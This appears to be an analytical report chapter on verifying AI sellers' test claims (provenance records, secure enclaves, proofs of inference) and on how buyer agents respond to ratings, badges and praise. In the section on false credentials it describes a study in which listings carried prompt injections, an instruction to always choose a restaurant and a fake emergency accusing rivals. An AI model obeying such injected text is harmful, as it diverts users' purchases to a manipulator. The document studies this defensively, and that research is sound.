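For pictures, video and documents, the main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera or program that creates a file attaches a signed record of its origin, including a hash of the file, and editing software can add its changes. To check the record, a verifier recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted issuers. This is quick and takes little computation. Some cameras and phones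 and several AI image generators attach these records.

Content Credentials can show that a certain camera took a photograph of a second-hand watch, but not that the seller owns the watch. Even the record of which camera took the photograph can be wrong. In 2025, Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer showed that the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture from another camera.

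Uploading a file or taking a screenshot often strips the provenance record. To address this, C2PA uses an invisible watermark or a stored fingerprint of the picture, which software can use to find the original record. A missing record is weak evidence of fraud where honest people's files often lose their records too.

### Running the test on secure hardware

None of these tools shows that the test took place. One way to show this is to run the test in an enclave, a part of a computer that the chip isolates from everything else on the machine, including its owner's software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running there. The chip produces a report containing a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the buyer can trace to the manufacturer. The report also includes a fresh random number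 from the buyer, so nobody can reuse an old report. This kind of attestation can establish which program ran, regardless of who owns the computer.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that could cover the 92% claim from test to purchase:

1. An enclave starts with published software and sends its signed report to the seller and the auditor.
2. The seller uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's secrets.
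3. The enclave runs the test and signs a record of the score with the hashes of the model, the questions and the test program.
4. A public log stores this record.
5. When a buyer sends a prompt, an enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the hash in the log. It then signs a record that links the prompt, the reply and the test score.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU). Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU, and the model ran at fewer than two tokens a second instead of 202. Most of the 48-fold increase in cost comes from the missing GPU, since the same work cost $2.61 on similar hardware without an enclave. The researchers think GPUs that support secure execution could cut the overhead to about five times.

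Memory limits also forced the prototype to use a compressed model, which answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad academic exam, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A record from the enclave would certify the lower score. If a seller tests one version and sells another, the hashes differ, and a buyer's software can detect the mismatch.

Buyers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have published several kinds of attack on secure hardware. The usual response is to fix the flaw and revoke trust in the vulnerable versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that buyers can choose which to trust, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model and the test.

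### Proving the computation with mathematics

A proof of inference doesn't require trust in a chip maker. The seller first publishes a commitment to its model, which *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes as a hash of all the model's weights. After the model answers a prompt, the seller's software produces a proof that the committed model generated that reply from that prompt. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

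Checking a proof takes far less work than running the model again. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains sumcheck, one of the methods behind this, which lets a buyer verify the total of a long list without adding it up. A language model's calculations consist largely of such totals.

A seller claims that the list 3, 5, 2, 7 adds up to 17. The seller states the totals of the two halves, 8 and 9, and the buyer checks that they add up to 17. The buyer then picks a random number, say 4, and calculates the value at 4 of the straight line that equals 8 at 0 and 9 at 1, which is 8 + 4 × (9 − 8) = 12. The seller merges the two halves of the list in the same way. The 3 and the 2 become 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1, and the 5 and the 7 become 5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13. The shorter list, −1 and 13, must add up to 12, which it does.

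A seller that claimed a total of 18 would have to misstate the total of at least one half of the list, for instance by giving 9 and 9. Its line would then reach 9 instead of 12, so the seller would have to lie about the shorter list too, and so on until one number was left, which the buyer can check against the commitment. Two different lines cross at most once, so the buyer misses a lie only if its random number is where they cross, which is extremely unlikely when there are billions of possible numbers. Each round halves the list, so a list of a billion numbers takes 30 rounds.

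Producing the proof is the slow part, though proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems can prove a whole reply at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents.

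Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents another system, FlashProve, which is now open source according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Song says proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary service needs to process the prompt. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation and reveals only the values along a path through the model. One such check can miss cheating elsewhere in the computation.

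| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One pass through the model | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | By default, one token after 1,024 others | 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A whole prompt and reply, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
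| Lightweight check | Llama-2-7B | Values along a path | 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | Only in part |

A seller could already prove a result like the 92% score this way. Suppose the test has 500 questions, each question and its answer take up 4,096 tokens together, and the seller proves them four at a time. By Solberg's figures, this would take about nine hours on one GPU and cost $22. The proofs would take up about 31 GB, and a buyer would need nearly an hour on one processor core to check them. Anyone with the answer key could then mark the answers.

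But the proof would apply to a slightly different model. Proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, while models normally run on rounded decimals, whose results can vary slightly between machines. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, scores on two standard exams stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. The loss is small, but a seller that proves 92% for the whole-number version should sell that version.

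Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights. A company that keeps its weights secret would need a zero-knowledge system such as FlashProve.

### Whether the buyer gets the tested model

A seller may test one model and then answer customers with a cheaper one or, as Song adds, with a stored answer to a similar question. Statistical tests can catch many such swaps for a few cents, but a proof can show whether the committed model produced a particular reply.

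Proving every reply would be expensive, since Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. The platform could demand proof of one reply in 100, chosen at random after delivery. At 6.4 cents a proof, that adds less than a tenth of a cent to the average reply. If swapping the model saves the seller 1 cent a reply, losing $1 for each failed proof would deter the swap. This works only if the seller normally serves the exact whole-number version of the model, because otherwise an honest seller would fail too.

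Song's own design avoids that problem by checking random samples of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, a seller could exploit that allowance to skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch wholesale swaps, and points out that mixing in a cheaper model for 49% of the tokens would require keeping both models loaded. Lowering the allowance to a tenth takes 6.6 times as many samples.

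Proofs also leave out things that matter to buyers. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check the random choice among possible words, and a reply the seller has cut short passes as a shorter reply. Song excludes the truth of information from outside tools. If the model reads a false price on a web page and repeats it, the proof will be valid even though the price is wrong.

### Where agents could publish these records

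Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the standard behind the agent registry described earlier, provides for this kind of evidence. Besides customer feedback, it lists three sources of trust: rerunning the work with a deposit at stake, proofs of inference, and secure hardware. The standard's third registry, for validation, is meant to record each checker's identity and verdict.

Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed that registry as pending in April 2026, with only test versions running while a working group finished the procedure for secure hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on a main network by 13 May, so agents had to rely on a reputation registry where about 99% of the ratings had no evidence of a payment or task. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that the standard was live on its own blockchain, but named only the identity and reputation registries.

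Companies can build substitutes. In February, Nillion (2026) announced a validation service for ERC-8004 agents on its own network, meant to show that an agent exists, is running and behaves as claimed. Checking that an agent is running is much easier than checking that its claims are true, so a buyer would need to know which of these a validator had checked.

### Genuine evidence that misleads

A seller can mislead buyers without forging anything by publishing only its best result. Suppose the test draws 500 questions at random from a large pool and the model's true success rate is 90%. About one run in 13 will score 92% or higher by luck. A seller that runs the test 20 times has almost a four in five chance of getting at least one such score, which it can publish with a valid proof. If the seller controls the random draw, it can search for a lucky set of questions on a cheap GPU and then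 pay for only one run in the enclave.

As with sellers that shop around for auditors, the remedy is to make sellers register each test in advance, here with the hash of the model and the number of runs. The auditor should also choose the questions after the seller has committed to a model. Otherwise, the seller can run the test in private and register only a run that it knows will go well. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can prove a committed model's result on inputs that an auditor has chosen. Xia and colleagues report that proving the operations it covers took 131 seconds for one 512-token input to a 13-billion-parameter model.

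A model may also score well because it saw the questions during training. The enclave would correctly record 92%, but the buyer would learn little about how the model handles new programs. The best defence is to write new questions after the model's hash appears in the log and keep them secret until the test.

An average can hide the result the buyer needs. Suppose 450 of the 500 questions concern simple faults and 50 concern security holes. A model that correctly answers 437 of the questions on simple faults and 23 of those on security holes does score 92%, but it finds fewer than half of the security holes. Separate scores for each kind of question would show this, as they do with ratings, but only if the test includes the kind of work the buyer needs.

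### What silence tells a buyer

Sellers with poor results may publish nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that this should not protect them, because buyers ought to treat silence as bad news.

Suppose models come in three equally common qualities, worth $12, $8 and $4 to a buyer. Every seller has a test report, which it can show or withhold but cannot falsify. If nobody shows a report, buyers pay the average, $8, so the sellers of $12 models do better by showing theirs. Only sellers of $8 and $4 models are then still withholding reports, and buyers offer them $6. The sellers of $8 models now do better by showing their reports too. Buyers can then infer that any seller still withholding a report has a $4 model, and they pay $4. Economists call this process unravelling.

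The argument assumes that showing evidence is free. If it costs $3, the best sellers still gain, because they keep $9 instead of $8. But the middle sellers would keep only $5, less than the $6 they get by staying silent, so disclosure can stop with the best sellers. If showing evidence costs less than $2, the middle sellers gain from it too. A $22 proof costs more than a single $8 sale brings in, but the cost per sale is negligible for a listing that sells thousands of times.

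Buyers must also know that the seller has evidence to show. If half of the sellers, spread evenly over the three qualities, have no report, the worst sellers who do have one can withhold it and look the same as those without. Models offered without a report are then worth $7 on average instead of $4, even if everyone else with a report shows it. As long as few sellers use enclaves or proofs of inference, a missing record should lower a buyer's estimate only a little.

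People don't draw the full inference from silence even when these conditions hold. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin gave one participant a secret number from 1 to 5, which that participant could reveal truthfully or withhold. The first participant earned more when a second participant guessed high, and the second earned more for an accurate guess. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it. Participants did reveal high numbers, but they often withheld lower ones, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. On average, those who stayed silent predicted the guesses correctly, so withholding was a sensible choice.

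Guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round. Buyers in a marketplace often don't get this feedback, particularly about credence qualities. A platform can draw attention to a missing test result by printing "no result supplied" where the score would be, or by ranking untested models below tested ones. Either would hurt honest sellers that cannot afford a test, so the platform may also need to pay for a newcomer's first test.

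## How buyer agents respond to ratings, badges and claims

A missing test result, a bad rating or a failed audit reduces a seller's sales only if buyers hold it against the seller. Suppose so few buyers react that exposure costs a seller of high-quality goods only a twentieth of its $36 of future profit, or $1.80. A lie that gains the seller $2 would then be profitable even if exposure were certain. A platform can collect a deposit whatever buyers do, but the effects of ratings, published audits and provenance all depend on how buyers react.

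### What a tenth of a star is worth

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how buyer agents respond to ratings and badges in a mock online shop. They copied eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. A model saw a screenshot of the eight products in two rows of four and had to buy the one that would suit a typical person. For each category, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions, varying the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigning tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". This let them separate the effect of each feature from the quality of the product.

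The table shows how often a model would choose a product after one change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time. The figures for a lower rating, a new row and a higher price follow from the effects that Allouah and colleagues estimated.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Rating 0.1 stars lower | 6.4% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
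| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

Losing a tenth of a star would cut a seller's sales by 36% to 54%, which is a strong deterrent, but one lie rarely lowers a rating that much. A seller with 100 five-star ratings has to receive three one-star ratings before its average falls by a tenth of a star. Buyers' sensitivity to ratings also makes fake ratings more valuable, since an extra tenth of a star would let a seller charge GPT-4.1 buyers 67% more without losing sales.

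These buyers seem much more responsive than the GPT-5.1 consumers in Erlei and Meub's experiment, who kept returning to experts that had cheated them. This may be because the mock shop printed a rating beside each price, while those consumers had to interpret their own bad experiences. However, the tasks and models also differed.

Sellers can make up for a slightly lower rating by paying for a better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, a paid place in the top row would offset a loss of about 0.22 stars, even after the penalty for the "Sponsored" tag. The offset would be 0.10 stars with GPT-4.1 and only 0.02 with Gemini. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulation that takes some of its biases from Allouah and colleagues' work, gives the top position almost nine times the weight of the whole range of quality and price. Ratings would hardly matter to such buyers, but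 that weight is an assumption, and the original estimates are much less extreme.

The "Overall Pick" badge would let a seller raise its price by 65% to 138% without losing sales, so a platform that reserved it for audited sellers would give them a large reward for honesty. However, the platform also has a reason to award the badge freely. With a 10% commission, it earns 80 cents on an $8 item, but $1.32 if the badge lets the seller charge 65% more.

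### What an unsupported sentence is worth

Buyer agents also respond to claims they cannot check, as Yang and colleagues found with padded listings. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect of such claims as a price premium. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the premium at that point for headphones. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

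| Added claim | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 15.1% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 15.4% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
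| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.3% |

For comparison, an established seller's real reputation on eBay was worth about 8.1% to human buyers. The goods and buyers were different, but a sentence that is free to write can evidently be worth as much as a long track record. The test's exact percentages are unreliable because rewording the request moved some of them by up to eight points. Responding to the claims was not foolish, since nothing in the test cast doubt on them and a popular product may well be better. GPT-4o also responded more to relevant recommendations. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from suitable experts was worth about 22%.

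In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), a superlative increased how often a software tool was chosen about as much as a checkable specification did. The study had two newer but small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between two tools. Adding a superlative such as "world-class" to a tool's description raised its share of choices by 31 percentage points with nano and 39 with mini. Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it by 28 and 40 points. Combining four kinds of praise raised it by 44 and 43 points.

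False claims added little to the effect of empty praise. In an earlier experiment with several models, Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to descriptions that already contained empty praise, and the tool's share fell by 2 points. This is a problem for auditors, who can penalise a false statistic but can hardly prove that a tool is not "world-class".

Praise could also lead the models to buy a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too small, praise raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and the rate for mini from 0% to 21%. For example, nano usually chose a praised file tool with a 5 MB limit to handle a 300 MB file. Neither model ever chose a tool that lacked the necessary language or region, so they may have had more trouble comparing quantities than noticing that something was missing.

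### False credentials and hidden instructions

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated markets where buyers can ask sellers questions, which a shop page doesn't allow. The main versions had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches the catalogue, questions the businesses' agents, receives priced offers and pays for one. An order that misses any requirement is worth nothing to the customer.

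When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But with an ordinary search, longer lists made the agents' choices worse. As the list grew from 3 to 100 restaurants, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers then added manipulative text to some listings. One version claimed that the restaurant was in the Michelin guide and had been nominated for a James Beard award. Another invented 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two more used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the buyer's agent. The basic injection told agents always to choose the restaurant, and the stronger one declared an emergency and accused named rivals of E. coli outbreaks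 and credit card fraud.

| Buyer's model | False credentials and invented popularity | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version had some success with restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments to the manipulator |
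| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | More payments, with these models especially vulnerable | Often all payments to the manipulator |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge |

The stronger models' resistance to false credentials is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they can recognise genuine ones. The agents had no independent way to check a Michelin listing, so a model that ignored false listings might ignore genuine ones too. Credentials would then give honest restaurants no advantage over dishonest ones. A better test would give some restaurants credentials with valid signatures and measure whether those restaurants won more orders.

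### The first offer usually wins

All the models strongly favored the first offer they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, was among the most biased toward the first offer and in some tests chose it every time. Even in its most balanced result, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's only 13.3%.

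A dishonest seller may be able to win a sale just by answering quickly. If the buyer agent pays before a second offer arrives, it never compares the two sellers' ratings or notices that only the slower one has a proof.

It is less certain how much harm early acceptance does. Bansal and colleagues tested list order with three identical businesses, and if the offers were identical too, taking the first one did not leave the customer worse off. They suspect that early acceptance helps explain why longer lists led to worse purchases, but they did not isolate its effect.

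### Keeping evidence apart from the sales pitch

A platform can show the buyer's model separate fields for price, limits and test results instead of the seller's prose. When Wang did this for tools with numerical limits, nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. About two-thirds of the gain came from the format and the rest from removing the sales text. For mini, only removing the sales text helped. Of the five models Wang tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its behavior when warned that some tools came from commercial partners.

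The fields help only if someone checks what goes into them, because a seller that fills in its own fields can lie there as easily as in prose. Wang did not test this. For a signed test result, a program could verify the signature and give the model only the score and the name of the laboratory. The model should also receive badges through a separate channel, so that a seller cannot imitate one by typing "Overall Pick" into its description.

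Separate fields do not remove the effect of order. Allouah and colleagues gave their models a plain ranked list of product data without pictures, and position still affected their choices. Telling the models to ignore it made little difference. The direction of the bias varies by model. With identical listings, both GPT-5.4 models strongly favored the first tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first only 21% of the time. Shuffling the list for each buyer would stop sellers from benefiting from a fixed position, but a buyer might still choose badly. The buyer's software could ask the model twice, with the order reversed the second time, and use a fixed rule if the answer changes.

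Such a rule can set how much evidence a claim needs. In the running example, a buyer should accept a claim of high quality only if it is at least 62.5% likely to be true. A program could use the seller's Beta score as a rough estimate of that probability. It would then exclude a newcomer, whose score is 0.5, but admit the same seller after one good rating raised the score to 0.667. Praise would not change the result, but one fake rating would be enough to admit a newcomer, so the program should count only ratings tied to payments. The model could then choose among the remaining offers based on taste.

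The buyer's software can hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together, so sellers would gain nothing by answering first. Bansal and colleagues did not test a deadline, so its benefit is still a guess. Long lists confused several of their agents, so the software should probably ask for only a few offers.

### When agents write the reviews

Buyer agents can also write reviews for other agents, reporting facts that people rarely record, such as how often a data feed failed or whether a delivery matched each line of the listing. But free text gives a dishonest reviewer another place to put praise or hidden instructions, so a review site for agents would do better to publish measurements as separate fields, with proof of payment and the name of the model that did the checking.

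The model's name matters because copies of one model may all miss the same fault. A hundred good reviews from reviewers that miss the same faults may provide little more evidence than one, so their Beta score of 0.990 should perhaps be closer to 0.667, the score for a single good review.

### One trick that works on every buyer

Shared mistakes also make a successful trick more profitable. Suppose 1,000 buyers are about to choose, and a seller with low-quality goods gains $5 from each one it deceives. If all the buyers run on one model, a trick that always works on that model earns the seller $5,000. If they are split evenly among ten models and the trick works on only one, it earns $500. A seller that has to spend $1,000 to find a trick would do so only when all the buyers run on one model.

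Finding a description that the buyer's model favors may not be hard, because a seller can often rent the same model and test its listings in private. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, an AI seller instructed not to invent features rewrote one product description in each category after seeing how often the buyer's model chose each product. The average gain was only 3 to 6 percentage points, but one rewrite raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 points. A seller willing to lie and keep trying could probably do better.

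Shared blind spots also make detection less likely. If ten buyers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a lie, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.1%. If they all notice the same things, that chance is 50%. A complaint-based penalty would then often come too late or not at all, and a single deposit on the listing would be far too small to cover the sales made in the meantime.

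Using several models helps only against tricks that fail on at least one of them. In Buecheler and colleagues' experiment, the value of an expert recommendation varied widely between models, but the claim of over 100,000 customers was worth at least 8% with every model that responded properly to the task. A buyer could require two models from different developers to approve a large purchase, but as with AI judges, the second adds little protection if the same listings deceive both.

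One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can fix a weakness for every buyer at once. But updates can also change how buyer agents choose in unexpected ways. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and that sales moved between products even though the listings had not changed.
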